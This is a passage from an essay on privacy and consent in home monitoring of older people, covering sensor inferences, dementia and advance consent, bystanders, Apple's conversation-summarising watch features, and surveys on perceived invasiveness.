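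| Where the data go | Average perceived risk (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| Nowhere: they stay on the device | 4.59 |
| To other devices in the home | 4.55 |
| Out over the internet | 4.89 |
| To the company that provides the assistant | 4.66 |
| To another company | 4.85 |

Zhang and colleagues found that perceived risk rose by about a third of a point when data left the home, and by a fifth of a point when data passed from the provider to another company. They describe the risk as surging, but these increases, though statistically significant, are small. Participants put the risk above the midpoint of the scale even for data that never left the device, so local processing alone would probably not reassure them.

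The interviews explain the increases better than the averages do. One participant said they had no control over data once it left the house. Another compared sharing with outside companies to "hiring a bodyguard who then invites strangers into your house". Perceived risk also depended on how the data would be used, as contextual integrity would predict. Participants saw less risk in giving their location for food recommendations (4.65) than for online shopping (4.89).

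These ratings measure people's fears, which may not match what companies do. But the fear of outside companies had some basis. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues checked public information about ten voice assistant providers and found that five reported sharing all the data they collected with third-party services.

### From bathroom visits to a suspected illness

In the flows described so far, a recipient learns roughly what the device recorded, but inference can reveal much more. Suppose Clare puts a motion sensor in the hall outside her mother's bathroom, and software combines its readings with those from Ruth's watch. The figures are invented, but the steps are the same as in the SINEW study.

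1. The watch registers that Ruth wakes at 1.08 a.m. and is asleep again by 1.30. The hall sensor registers movement at 1.10 and 1.16.
2. The software combines these readings and records one bathroom visit and 22 minutes awake.
3. After several months, it has a baseline for Ruth: one visit a night and about seven hours' sleep.
4. For ten nights in a row, it counts four visits and about five hours' sleep.
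5. It compares this change with patterns from other people whose diagnoses are known, and tells Clare that her mother may have a urinary infection.

The suspicion may be wrong, since diabetes, heart failure, a new water tablet or an extra cup of tea at bedtime can also send people to the bathroom at night. Either way, it concerns an intimate matter that nobody disclosed. Ruth may not suspect an illness herself. She may even have agreed to both devices, thinking of one as a step counter and the other as a way to switch on the hall light.

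This is awkward for the access account, because it is hard to say what Clare accessed when there was no record of an infection for her to open. A defender can answer that Clare now knows something intimate about her mother, however she came by it. But people often work things out from what they properly know. A neighbour who notices Ruth's bathroom light at one, three and five in the morning may reach the same conclusion, and few would accuse him of invading her privacy. It is also unclear what Ruth has lost, on this account, if the inference is false. Clare has then learned nothing about her mother's health, yet Ruth still has to answer questions about her bladder.

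The control account has a problem at an earlier stage. Ruth can decide whether to wear the watch, but she can't decide whether to allow an inference she doesn't know is possible. To refuse every signal that might reveal something private, she would have to refuse nearly all of them.

Under contextual integrity, it is hard to decide which type of information this is, and so whether the norms for movement or the stricter ones for health apply. Nissenbaum compares data to a food chain, in which analysts make higher-order data out of lower-order data. In her example, a medical insurer acquires the records of a fitness-tracking company and uses step counts, weight and similar data to predict who has heart disease. She argues that if a heart condition calls for medical confidentiality, it still does when a company infers it from step counts. Companies commonly assume instead that the looser rules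 for step counts also cover the prediction.

She adds that the stricter norms may sometimes have to apply further down the chain, so that a signal gets more protection because of what it can reveal. Ruth's bathroom visits would then count as health information from the start. One person Zhang and colleagues interviewed came to much the same view, regarding energy-use data as private after realising that the use of smart lights could reveal when someone sleeps.

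The obvious objection is that almost any signal from a home can reveal something about health, so the strict norms would cover everything. Many companies also hold that they may draw any conclusions they like from data they obtained properly. Rumbold and Wilson, in *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, discuss a case that challenges this view. In 2014 Samaritans, a suicide-prevention charity, launched an app called Radar. It alerted users when someone they followed on Twitter posted messages that suggested distress or suicidal thoughts. All the posts were public, but the writers had not announced that they might be suicidal.

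The Radar case suggests a distinction between drawing a conclusion and passing it on. The neighbour who notices Ruth's light may conclude what he likes. If he telephones her insurer, he starts a new flow of health information, with its own recipient and transmission principle, which others can judge like any other flow. The same applies to a monitoring company. This answer doesn't require strict protection for every creak of a floorboard, but someone outside the company does need to know what the software has concluded.

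Nissenbaum regards raw signals as a deeper problem for her theory. A single impulse from a motion detector appears to mean nothing, so no norm covers it, and a company could collect millions of impulses and find a meaning for them later. In a home, the location often supplies some of the meaning, since a sensor outside a bathroom will plainly record visits to the bathroom. Her worry applies more to the numbers a router gathers from its radio signals, because hardly anyone has expectations about who should receive those.

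### "No camera and no name, so no loss of privacy"

Assurances like Comcast's about WiFi Motion suggest an argument:

1. If a system has no camera, nobody sees the resident.
2. If it records no name, its data are not about anyone in particular.
3. A person loses privacy only if somebody sees her or learns something about her in particular.
4. Therefore a system with no camera and no name costs her no privacy.

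A silhouette sensor in the bathroom is a hard case for the premise about cameras. Suppose it uses radar or measures distances to produce a grey outline of a body without a face. If Clare opens an app and watches the outline undress and sit on the toilet, she is seeing her mother. A man who watched Ruth through frosted bathroom glass could not excuse himself by saying that he couldn't make out her features. Even if the room were empty when Clare opened the live view, she would have looked into a private room, like Inness's peeping Tom.

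The premise is more plausible if only software receives the outline, deletes it, and sends just the message "possible fall". Nobody then sees Ruth, so on the access account she keeps her physical privacy, provided a machine's processing doesn't count as seeing. On the control account, her privacy depends on whether she can switch the sensor off. She may feel watched either way, but that doesn't settle whether anyone is watching.

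Leaving out names doesn't make sensor data anonymous in a home with one resident. Ruth's hall sensor doesn't record her name, but she lives alone and the account is tied to her address. Apart from the weekends when her grandson stays, movement at three in the morning is hers. Researchers have used Wi-Fi signals to recognise people by their walk, but identifying Ruth doesn't require that. A stranger who found the log without the account details might not know whose it was, but the company and Clare do. Removing the account details doesn't always prevent identification. Nissenbaum cites many demonstrations that analysts can identify people in supposedly anonymous data by matching it with other records. Leaving out names protects people better in a shared home, unless one of them has a distinctive routine, such as leaving for work at five.

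Participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues had similar doubts. With a promise of anonymisation, they saw sharing data with the provider as about as risky as keeping it on the device. The promise usually lowered the perceived risk of sharing with outside companies too, but for most categories of data it didn't lower it to that level. One participant thought it impossible to anonymise the layout or sounds of a home. Another objected to an insurer receiving data from a smart light bulb, even if the data was anonymous.

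The remaining premise, about what counts as losing privacy, is the hardest of the three to assess. Suppose a program on the company's server calculates every night the probability that Ruth has an infection, and no person ever reads the result. On the access account, she has lost no privacy, as with the shut diary. She has lost some on the control account, because she had no say over the calculation. In terms of contextual integrity, the company has received the signals whether or not an employee looks at them, so the answer depends on whether Ruth's sharing them with a monitoring service covers this use.

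What happens to the result matters more than the choice of account. If the program deletes it at once, Ruth has little to complain about. If the company stores it, an employee, a hacker or a future owner of the company could read it, which is the kind of risk Macnish describes. If another program acts on it, by raising her premium or showing her advertisements for incontinence pads, the comparison with the diary no longer holds. A company is then treating her as ill although no human being has learned anything about her. Her carer may also see the advertisements and infer the result, even though nobody at the company read it.

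Macnish could keep the third premise by describing the higher premium as a harm that involves no loss of privacy. But the argument would then be a much weaker defence of the company than it seems, because Ruth can have a serious complaint about a system even if she loses no privacy in his sense.

There are still good reasons to prefer a motion sensor to a video camera. Without a camera, no picture of Ruth undressed can leak, and if the log doesn't include her name, an outsider who gets hold of it has more work to do to identify her. But Ruth can't tell from this what the software concludes about her or who receives those conclusions.

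## Consent from the person monitored and from everyone else

Consent is permission to do something to a person that one would otherwise have no right to do. Ruth's consent to monitoring is valid only if she has the capacity to decide, knows what she is agreeing to, agrees voluntarily and can later change her mind. *Should Alexa diagnose Alzheimer's?* (Simon, Evans and colleagues, 2022) cites a 1972 American court ruling that describes consent as the "informed exercise of a choice", which requires a chance to weigh the options and their risks.

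They apply this standard to an invented case set in 2030. Janice is 77 and lives alone. Her daughter Maggie, who works in another city, buys her a smart speaker that looks for early signs of cognitive impairment and alerts Maggie to changes in Janice's speech. If a doctor tested her memory in a clinic, Janice would know about the test and could ask questions or refuse. At home she would more likely get a click-through agreement, a long legal document that people accept by pressing a button.

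Capacity means being able to understand the options, see how they apply to one's own situation, and express a choice with reasons. A patient deciding about an operation needs capacity only until the decision is made. Monitoring goes on for years after the decision. Janice might understand what the speaker does when Maggie plugs it in but later forget that it is listening or who gets the reports.

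Few people read the agreements that are supposed to inform them. Simon and colleagues mention a Wi-Fi company whose terms of use committed 22,000 people to 1,000 hours of community service, including cleaning toilets. Even a careful reader learns only what the device does now, and an update can change what data it collects and how the company analyses that data.

The agreement is also take-it-or-leave-it. Janice may want music and the weather forecast but not an assessment of her memory, and the company can refuse to offer them separately. People can also apply pressure, for instance if a daughter hints that the alternative is a care home. In nursing homes the sensors may come with the room. *Algorithmic harms and digital ageism in the use of surveillance technologies* points out that residents may have few homes to choose from, so moving into one with monitoring may not be a free choice.

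Withdrawing from monitoring at home is difficult. A patient can end a memory test by walking out of the clinic, but Ruth would have to leave her own house. She can take off her watch, but the switch for the router's motion sensing is on Clare's phone. Even if the sensing is switched off, the company keeps the readings and conclusions it already holds.

### Consent to a device, a signal and an inference

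When Ruth agrees to a watch, she may be agreeing to the device on her wrist, to the signal it records, or to whatever software infers from that signal. She could accept the device but not the recording, or accept both and still object to the inference.

Alan Knue directs a programme in Washington State that advises disabled and older people on assistive technology. He told KUOW in *Assistive tech for older adults is becoming increasingly automated* that the maker of a medication app may learn which medicines a person takes and work out her illnesses from them. Somebody who wanted a reminder to take her tablets would then have disclosed a diagnosis. Knue wants people to understand this before they are monitored.

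A company can tell people what their data could reveal only if the method for inferring it already exists. Suppose Ruth agrees in 2026 to let a company store her sleep records, and in 2030 the company develops software that estimates the risk of dementia from sleep. It could run the software on her old records without collecting anything more from her. When she agreed to the storage, nobody could have told her that the records would be used this way.

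The company might ask Ruth at the start to accept any future health inference. She would be consenting, but to something nobody could yet describe to her. Asking again for each new inference would keep her informed, though after many requests she would probably press "accept" without reading. As a compromise, she could agree in advance to certain kinds of inference and to who receives them. For example, she could allow anything about falls to go to Clare, but require the company to ask before it looks for signs of memory loss. She would still have to trust the company to put each new inference in the right category.

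### When the capacity to agree is failing

Simon and colleagues see "something of a paradox" in monitoring for dementia. Valid consent has to come before cognitive decline, but the decline may have begun before anyone asks for consent. The problem is worst for systems meant to detect dementia early, because the people they can help most are those whose consent is most open to doubt.

People with mild dementia can often still decide whether to be monitored, and may resent others assuming that they can't. A woman with dementia interviewed for *A balancing act*, a study of alert systems for missing people, had too often seen people like her "treated like they no longer have any brains". But dementia progresses, and families need some way to make the decision when the person no longer can.

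One proposal is to ask people about monitoring while they can still decide, using an advance directive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* defines an advance directive as instructions a person leaves for future medical decisions in case she loses the capacity to make them. In *Ethical concerns with the use of intelligent assistive technology*, Wangmo, Lipps and colleagues (2019) interviewed 20 health professionals and researchers in Switzerland, Germany and Italy, and most of those who discussed directives favoured using them for monitoring too. One participant suggested that a healthy person could state whether he would want to be found if he ever had dementia and got lost in the forest.

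Berridge, Turner and colleagues built a web application called Let's Talk Tech, which they describe in *Advance Planning for Technology Use in Dementia Care* (2022). A person with mild Alzheimer's disease goes through it with a relative or other carer. It covers location tracking, sensors in the home, web cameras and companion robots. For each, it explains the main risks and benefits, prompts the two to talk, and records whether the person with dementia would accept the technology, refuse it or accept it on conditions. It also offers alternatives, so that refusing a technology doesn't seem to mean refusing help. The pair can change the record later.

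In a pilot, 33 pairs enrolled and 29 finished, and more than 90% of participants thought the information was balanced. This shows that people with mild dementia can take part in such a discussion and find it useful, but not whether their partners followed their wishes years later. All the pairs lived together and all but one were couples, so the results may not apply to a daughter who lives in another town.

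Advance consent requires families to discuss monitoring beforehand, but participants in *A balancing act* said that people typically don't discuss alert systems until somebody has gone missing. Berridge and colleagues also cite evidence that older people find it hard to imagine what being monitored will be like. If Ruth can't give informed consent today to an inference that doesn't exist yet, putting her agreement in a directive won't make it informed.

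If no directive covers the case, a proxy can decide. The professionals whom Wangmo and colleagues interviewed thought that a proxy should understand what the device does and choose what the patient would have wanted. But relatives may be poor judges of that. *Do Older Adults and Their Children Agree* (Berridge, 2019) compared the views of 18 women who received home-delivered meals with those of 10 of their adult children. The children liked location tracking, home sensors and web cameras more than their mothers did. They also underestimated how well their mothers understood the technology and how important it was to involve them fully in the decision.

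*Control Matters in Elder Care Technology* attributes the difference in preferences to the different risks and benefits for parent and child. Clare, for example, would sleep better knowing that a sensor was on in her mother's bedroom, but Ruth, her mother, would be the one monitored. In *Distance caregiving using smart home technologies*, a study of people without siblings who care for their parents from afar, many participants would put their parents' wishes above other considerations, though one thought privacy unnecessary between relatives. The ten children in *Control Matters* are too few to show how often proxies misjudge a parent's wishes. But the mothers they misjudged could explain their own views in a long interview, which is a good reason not to turn to a proxy while it is still possible to ask the parent.

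People can still be asked for consent well into the illness if the questions are simple enough. In *How older adults with mild cognitive impairment relate to technology*, researchers used plain language, gave less information at a time, repeated it, and treated consent as something to maintain throughout the study. A family could do the same by raising the subject again every few months, perhaps while showing the person the sensor.

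Ruth may answer differently each time. A service provider quoted in *Implications of Public Disclosure of Personal Information in a Mobile Alert App* said that capacity is "not an on/off button", and that a person may be completely fine with an alert system one day and not at all fine with it the next. If Clare keeps asking until Ruth says yes, the renewed consent is worthless. Clare could instead pause the monitoring whenever Ruth says no and ask again another day, but Ruth might fall while it is off.

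A person who can no longer discuss monitoring may still show that she dislikes it. Some of the professionals in the study by Wangmo and colleagues proposed watching people with moderate or advanced dementia for agitation or discomfort, and treating these as grounds to revoke earlier consent. The person doesn't need to remember anything, but someone has to interpret her behaviour correctly. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers tried out wearable contact-tracing devices in care homes. According to *‘Smart’ BLE wearables for digital contact tracing in care homes*, many residents took the devices off and put them in drawers, handbags or tissue boxes. A resident who does this may be refusing to be tracked, but she may also find the strap uncomfortable or be tidying up. Peterson, St Louis and Flannagan (2025), in *Enhancing Enrollment and Adherence in Long-Term Wearable Research on Dementia*,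 found various reasons for removal in the 58 studies they reviewed, including skin irritation and a habit of taking off jewellery.

The absence of protest is even easier to misread. Ruth can pull off a wristband but not a radar sensor in the ceiling, which she may not know is there. A family carer interviewed for *Between empowerment, patronization, and surveillance* pointed out that people with dementia might not notice constant filming. Peterson and colleagues also report that participants in several studies valued devices that were easy to hide, such as in a shoe or on a belt, partly because people with dementia were less likely to resist or remove them. Hiding a device makes data collection more reliable, but it also makes refusal nearly impossible. If Clare slips a tracker into her mother's shoe and Ruth walks about calmly, that is not evidence that Ruth accepts it.

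None of these methods is good enough alone, but each can be used to correct the others. Ruth's answer at 79 is a better guide for Clare than Clare's own worries, but Ruth's behaviour at 84 may show that the answer no longer fits.

### When the later self resists what the earlier self approved

Suppose Ruth, at 79 and mentally competent, agrees in writing to a bedroom sensor that alerts her daughter Clare if she gets up at night and doesn't return to bed. At 84, Ruth has moderate dementia. She hangs a cardigan over the sensor every evening and tells her carer that somebody is looking at her. When Clare takes the cardigan down on her visits, she may be carrying out her mother's wishes or overriding them.

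Philosophers have argued about a similar conflict over medical treatment. Andrew Firlik, then a medical student, met Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease. She painted the same picture every day and read her mystery novel in no particular order, and he thought her one of the happiest people he had ever known. Ronald Dworkin, in *Life's Dominion*, asked readers to imagine that Margo had signed a directive refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia. Dworkin thought her doctors should respect the directive because it expressed her considered view of how her whole life should go. Rutenkroger, in *Navigating dementia and delirium*, also defends the moral authority of directives in dementia, and recommends that professionals help people understand them. The obvious objection is that Margo is enjoying her life now, and would die because of a preference she no longer has.

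Ruth's case is easier than Margo's in some respects. Margo's directive was a refusal, so her doctors would violate it by treating her. Ruth only allowed monitoring, so Clare would break no instruction if she left the cardigan where it was. Clare can also remove the sensor for a fortnight to see whether her mother is calmer, whereas nobody can undo a death. And part of what is bad about monitoring is the feeling of being watched, which Ruth only imagined at 79 but has at 84. All of this favours treating persistent resistance as a withdrawal of consent.

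The case becomes much harder if Ruth foresaw it. She might have written that Clare should keep the sensor on even if Ruth objected, because she would rather be annoyed than lie on the floor all night. Ruth herself would then have given Clare a reason to persist. Clare should still find out what Ruth is objecting to. If it is the small red light, a piece of tape may solve the problem. Hiding the sensor might also stop the distress, but it would take away Ruth's only remaining way to object, so Clare would need a stronger reason than convenience. An instruction like Ruth's can justify keeping the sensor on through some bad evenings, but it is a much weaker justification for years of fear.

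Ruth's earlier and later wishes can also conflict in the other direction. She might have refused all cameras at 79 but, at 84, be delighted to see Clare's face on the kitchen display. Her pleasure in the video calls counts, but she may not know that relatives with permission can open the camera without her answering, which may be what she objected to at 79. Clare could respect both wishes by turning off that setting and keeping the calls.

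### Family, carers and children

Everyone else who enters the home must also be considered, because the monitor may capture their data too. Simon and colleagues call this "bycatching", after fish caught in a net meant for another species. In their example, Janice's speaker might pick up signs of cognitive decline in a roommate and attribute them to Janice. Janice could then find her bank transfers blocked, and she could read a report on the roommate's speech that the roommate never agreed to. The speaker might also record a carer's phone call to her lawyer.

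Relatives who depend on monitoring also dislike being recorded by it. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dilemmas in the usage of community-based home care and smart home care*, interviewed 20 family carers of older people with mild cognitive impairment in Guiyang, China. One carer's community had installed a camera to stop the carer's father from getting lost. It had a direct view of the living room and recorded the whole family's daily life, which left the carer feeling they had no privacy. Another carer had put a camera in his mother's room, then felt uncomfortable watching her change her clothes. A third noticed a fault in the connection and worried that strangers might be able to see into the home.

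These complaints come from three people, in interviews that lasted 20 to 40 minutes and dealt mostly with other burdens of care, which is too little to establish how common the experience is. The son was uncomfortable even though he had chosen the camera himself. He had wanted to know that his mother was safe, and the camera showed him much more than that. Chen and colleagues interviewed only carers, so the study doesn't include his mother's opinion of the arrangement.

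Participants in *Engaging Older Adults to Guide the Development of Passive Home Health Monitoring*, older people considering monitoring for themselves, insisted on being able to switch it off to protect their own privacy and that of grandchildren and house guests. They did not want it to monitor young children at all. They also didn't want their families to know when they were "entertaining".

Bystanders' concerns depend on why they are in the house. The relative in Guiyang did not want the living room recorded, while a paid carer may worry about a record of her work. A switch controlled by the owner would help a grandchild visiting for the weekend more than the carer, because an owner who wants to check on the carer has a reason to leave the system on. Ruth might happily pause the speaker when her friends come to play cards, but Clare might be glad to have it on at eight every weekday morning.

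### Apple's Live Rewind and Siri Recap

A visitor can also bring monitoring into a home by wearing a smartwatch. On 9 September 2026, Apple announced Live Rewind and Siri Recap, which turn nearby speech into text on its newest watches, the Series 12 and Ultra 4. Rijo (2026) reports in *Apple blocks under-18s from Apple Watch features that listen to conversations* that they first became available on 3 November, in a developer test version of the watch's software. Both are off until the wearer turns them on. They are not available in China and will not initially be available in the European Union.

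The table compares them using the descriptions on Apple's support page. The page lists no signal to other people for Siri Recap, and Rijo confirms there is none.

| | Live Rewind | Siri Recap |
|---|---|---|
| How it starts | The wearer presses the watch's dial twice | The wearer switches it on or sets a schedule by time or place |
| What the wearer gets | The last 15 seconds of speech, word for word | A short summary of each conversation |
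| Where processing happens | On the watch and iPhone, unless the wearer saves the text or asks Siri about it | On the watch, the iPhone and Apple's servers |
| How long the text lasts | About 30 seconds after the screen dims, unless saved | Up to 7 days if the wearer sets it to delete automatically, unless saved |
| Signal to people nearby | A chime and an animation on the screen | None |

Apple also published an eleven-page privacy paper. *Apple's Audio Intelligence turns your watch into something that listens all day* (2026), a blog post by an analyst who extracts data from Apple devices professionally, goes through the paper in detail. When Siri Recap is on, a small model on the watch checks whether anyone nearby is speaking. If so, sound enters a rolling buffer like an Echo's, but in a sealed part of the chip that neither apps nor Apple can read. The watch encrypts the sound and sends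 it to a similar compartment in the wearer's iPhone. The phone transcribes it, cuts the transcript to less than half its length and deletes the audio. It then sends the shortened text to Apple's servers, along with context such as calendar entries or the label "home". A model there writes the summary and returns it.

Apple says that "no recording exists", that its servers do not keep the text, and that only the wearer can read the summaries she stores. This protects against leaks of people's voices, and the analyst finds the design more convincing than a promise to delete stored audio. But someone who spoke in confidence may care more about what she said than about the sound of her voice, and the wearer can still read a summary of what she said, edit it, keep it and export it to other apps.

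In *With the New Apple Watch, Everyone Will Record What Everyone Says* (2026), Cox describes trying Siri Recap in a café. It summarised his chat with a barista, who didn't know about it, and the barista's conversations with other customers, including their holiday plans and the city where somebody's girlfriend's family lived. Cox had been typing and hadn't consciously heard these details. Bot Mutiny's *Apple Watch Siri Recap Summarized Conversations the Wearer Wasn't Part Of* (2026) reports that at home, Cox's watch captured his partner's therapy session and parts of a telephone call in another room. His partner read the summary of the therapy session and said it was inaccurate.

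This was one reporter's trial of unfinished software, and Apple may improve it, but the trial bears on several of the measures Apple lists for protecting people nearby. Siri Recap is supposed to favour conversations the wearer takes part in, but it didn't always do so in Cox's trial. It leaves out speakers' names unless somebody mentions them, but in a home with two people the wearer can usually tell who spoke. Apple says it filters out some sensitive material and gives examples such as financial data and identity numbers, but not health. The ban on users under 18 applies only to the person wearing the watch, so Clare's son couldn't turn on Siri Recap, but his mother's watch could summarise what he told his grandmother.

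Live Rewind does at least play a chime, but only after the watch has captured the 15 seconds of speech, so people are alerted too late to refuse. Cox also found that people in conversation sometimes didn't hear the chime.

Thorin Klosowski of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Whittaker (2026), in *Watch what you say*, that Apple's approach protects its customers but does little for anybody else. Whittaker adds that Apple hasn't explained how other people can opt out. Apple gives its customers' guests no notice like the one it gives outsiders who meet with its employees. That notice, the *Myna Third-Party Participant Notice*, explains how an internal tool summarises the meetings and what happens to the text.

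People have always remembered conversations and written them down without asking, and the features could help somebody like Ruth if she missed a word or wanted to recall what the doctor told her on the telephone. This is a good defence of using them openly, for conversations she is part of. It doesn't cover what happened in the café, where the watch gave Cox notes on conversations he had no memory of because he hadn't been listening. The barista did not agree to the summary, whether or not it legally counts as a recording, and people can't see the watch taking notes the way they can see somebody with a pen. Some American states require everyone's consent to a recording, and New Hampshire's justice department is reviewing the features, according to Cox (2026), in *State Attorneys General Are Looking Into Apple Watch’s Always Listening AI Features*.

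### "The account holder agreed, so the monitoring is consented to"

This claim is true if the account holder lives alone, is the person monitored, understands the system and never has visitors. It can also be true when one person agrees on behalf of another. Clare can generally decide for her nine-year-old son. If Ruth had given Clare power of attorney and then lost the capacity to decide, Clare might be able to decide for her too. Or Ruth might have understood the system, wanted it and asked her daughter to deal with the app.

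In each of these cases, Clare has authority because she is the boy's mother, or Ruth's legal proxy, or is doing what Ruth asked, not because she holds the account. If a neighbour set up the same account for Ruth as a favour, he would have the same password and settings, but nobody would think he could consent to the monitoring of her sleep. While Ruth is able to decide, she is the person to ask for consent.

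A defender of the claim might say that households need somebody to make the rules, and that visitors accept them by coming in. This argument has some force, at least for guests who know about the sensors and can easily stay away. But the home is Ruth's and Clare lives in another town, so the argument supports Ruth's authority over what happens there rather than Clare's. The carer would lose the work if she stayed away, so her agreement may not be voluntary even if she signs a form.

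Requiring everyone's consent would also lead to absurd results, such as a plumber who came for half an hour insisting that Ruth's fall detector be turned off. A motion reading reveals so little that it seems enough to tell him the sensor is there. A microphone that could summarise the carer's call to her lawyer reveals much more, so the household should either get her agreement or give her somewhere to talk out of its range. Simon and colleagues suggest a visible indicator that reminds bystanders when monitoring is on. This would help both visitors, but it wouldn't give them any control over the monitoring.

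Sometimes a family has a reason not to ask for consent. In the invented case, a neighbour notices bruises on Janice's arms, and the carer says she grabbed Janice to prevent a fall. Maggie plays back the speaker's audio and hears the carer shouting, then loud bangs. If the carer could have switched off the speaker, Maggie might have learned nothing. Suspected abuse can be a good reason to record somebody without her consent, but Maggie would have to defend the recording on that ground, not on her own acceptance of the speaker's terms. She would also have to be careful about what she concluded from it because, as Simon and colleagues point out, the recording suggests abuse but is also consistent with the carer's story.

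## Perceived invasiveness and its effect on acceptance

Perceived invasiveness is how much a person feels watched or intruded on by a system, regardless of what data it collects. Ruth is the best judge of that feeling, but she is much worse at judging how much privacy she has lost, because she can't see most of what happens to the data.

How invasive a system feels does not always reflect how much data it collects, and even one that collects a great deal can go unnoticed. The devices in this table are invented, but all of them could plausibly be in Ruth's home.

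| | Feels invasive | Goes unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Takes little | A camera pointing at her armchair, which Clare unplugged months ago | A door contact that switches on the hall light and stores nothing |
| Takes much | A bedroom camera that Clare can open at any time | A mat under the mattress that sends her sleep, pulse and breathing to a company every night |

The unplugged camera can still do some harm. If Ruth avoids her armchair because of it, she has lost the use of part of her living room, even though nobody is watching. Clare could solve this by telling her mother that the camera is off, or by putting it in a cupboard. The mat is harder to deal with because Ruth feels no discomfort that would prompt her to ask what it does.

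Real products can go unnoticed in the same way. Khatun, Sheikh Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Smart Home Device Users' Responses to their (Un)Confirmed Privacy Expectations*, recall that Google sold a home security hub, Nest Secure, without disclosing that it contained a microphone. Owners who didn't know about the microphone could not have felt monitored by it, whether or not it picked anything up.

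### Obtrusiveness

Researchers who study home monitoring often ask about obtrusiveness, which is broader than perceived invasiveness. *Defining Obtrusiveness in Home Telehealth Technologies* (Hensel, Demiris and Courtney, 2006) defines it as a user's overall judgement that a technology has features or effects that are both undesirable and physically or psychologically prominent. The paper lists eight dimensions of obtrusiveness. The examples in the table are invented.

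| Dimension | What Ruth might object to |
|---|---|
| Physical | The hub hums all night |
| Usability | The watch's charger is too fiddly for her fingers |
| Privacy | A sensor intrudes on her bedroom, or the company collects personal information |
| Function | The bed sensor reports that she is up when she is asleep |
| Human interaction | Clare visits less often because she can check the app |
| Self-concept | Visitors see her emergency pendant and treat her as frail |
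| Routine | She has to plan her evening around charging the watch |
| Sustainability | She may not be able to afford the subscription next year |

Perceived invasiveness is mostly a matter of privacy. A humming hub is obtrusive even if a resident never feels watched by it. A silent microphone the size of a grain of rice takes up almost no space and needs no attention, but it may feel very invasive once the resident learns it is there.

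Some researchers use a shorter definition of obtrusiveness that leaves out whether the user minds. *I had eyes on me to help me* (Oh, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) based its interview questions on how physically or mentally prominent a monitoring device seems to the person living with it. One participant sat directly in front of her sensor and liked to watch its light. She found the device prominent but not unwelcome, so it was not obtrusive under the original definition.

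### Silhouettes, cameras and wearables

Oh and colleagues interviewed people with mild cognitive impairment who had lived with a depth sensor for a year. All lived alone in communities for older people in Philadelphia. The sensor, mounted in the living room, measured how they walked, and software checked for changes that might mean a higher risk of falling. Of the 78 people who enrolled, 67 completed the year, and the researchers analysed interviews with 30 of these, chosen at random. Their average age was 73, and 26 were women.

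Many worried at first that the sensor would show them undressed. Some felt better once they understood that they appeared only as silhouettes, and one woman said she learned all she needed to know from seeing the picture on the monitor. Others were less easily reassured and avoided walking around undressed or wore thick coats indoors.

The explanation changed how people felt, but the system still extracted measurements of their walking from the silhouettes and sent data to storage on a remote server. One 73-year-old man said that such technology "steps on your privacy a little", yet had no concerns about how the data were collected. Oh and colleagues suggest that participants thought of being watched and having data collected as separate, much like physical and informational privacy.

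*Engaging Older Adults to Guide the Development of Passive Home Health Monitoring* reports a very different reaction to such images. Its early participants objected so strongly to any sensor that could produce a picture of a body, whether from heat, depth or radio waves, that the engineers switched to a radio sensor that produces no picture. These participants were discussing a proposal, while those in Philadelphia had already agreed to have a sensor. Silhouettes may be less disturbing in practice than people expect, or the people most disturbed by the idea may never have joined the Philadelphia study.

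For *Co-constructing stories with patients with heart failure*, Nieuwenhuys, van Iterson and colleagues (2026) interviewed six patients of a Dutch hospital who weighed themselves and took their blood pressure at home, then typed the results into an app. The researchers asked them to imagine a largely automatic system with many sensors, which would also collect information about their daily lives. A 77-year-old man said living with such a system would be like wearing a prison anklet, because he would feel mentally shackled to his illness. He objected partly to being reminded that he was a patient, which could happen even if nobody was watching him.

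Some of the patients said they would prefer an implanted chip to a camera. A chip is more invasive surgically, but it would not show what they looked like or record private moments unrelated to their hearts. Nieuwenhuys and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people refused to have a camera at home even when researchers promised it would detect 20% more cases of worsening disease.

Wearables seem to cause less discomfort. In *Conditional acceptance of emotion-recognition-enabled smart care devices*, Yi, Song and colleagues (2026) surveyed 506 adults in China about hypothetical devices that would detect pain, anxiety or distress. Given a choice of sensing methods, 61.3% preferred a wearable that takes readings from the body. This shows which method feels least intrusive, but it doesn't measure how much each method reveals. Clare could learn more about Ruth from a wristband that infers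 anxiety than from a camera that only detects falls.

A device's appearance also affects acceptance. *A review of older adults' acceptance of health monitoring tools* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) covers 49 studies and reports that large devices can embarrass people because visitors notice them. In one study of fall detectors, being discreet mattered more than what the device could do. The heart patients wanted a single device because sensors all over the house would make them feel monitored in more rooms. By that reasoning, one speaker containing a camera, a microphone and ultrasound should feel less invasive than three separate devices, even if it collects the same data.

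### The room, the reason and the recipient

*Engaging Older Adults* measured how comfort with sensors depends on circumstances. Between 2018 and 2022, researchers surveyed 112 people aged 50 or over in and around New York, none of whom needed continuous care. The survey asked how many sensors they would be comfortable having at home in general, when home alone, and when sick or in need of continuous monitoring. The answers ranged from no sensors to as many as needed, in as many rooms as needed.

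People were more comfortable with having as many sensors as needed when they imagined being home alone (odds ratio 1.46, 95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.95) or sick (2.21, 1.52 to 3.21) than they were in general. The paper describes people as "2.21 times more likely" to want this many sensors when sick, which makes the difference sound larger than it is, because an odds ratio compares odds rather than percentages. For example, if 40% of people were comfortable in general, these odds ratios would mean that about 49% were comfortable when home alone and about 60% when sick.

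Illness increased acceptance most in the most private rooms. The odds of accepting several sensors were 3.66 times as high when sick as when healthy for the bedroom, 3.41 times as high for the bathroom, and 1.75 times as high for the kitchen. People were generally less comfortable with sensors in the bedroom and bathroom to begin with.

Willingness depends on both how invasive a system feels and how much good a person expects from it, so the rise in willingness in these figures doesn't show on its own that a bathroom sensor feels less invasive to someone who is ill. She may dislike it just as much but think that lying undiscovered on the floor would be worse.

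Willingness to share the data also depended on who would receive it. About 80% would regularly share it with a doctor, nurse or other health professional and 71% with family, but fewer than 60% with a monitoring company, friends or neighbours. Being sick made people more willing to share with a monitoring company or a professional carer, but made no significant difference for doctors or family, whom most people already trusted with the data. In the survey by Yi and colleagues, 49.0% would share data about their emotions with family, 27.3% with doctors or carers, and 10.1% with nobody. Respondents could choose only one answer, so those who chose family may also have been willing to share with a doctor.

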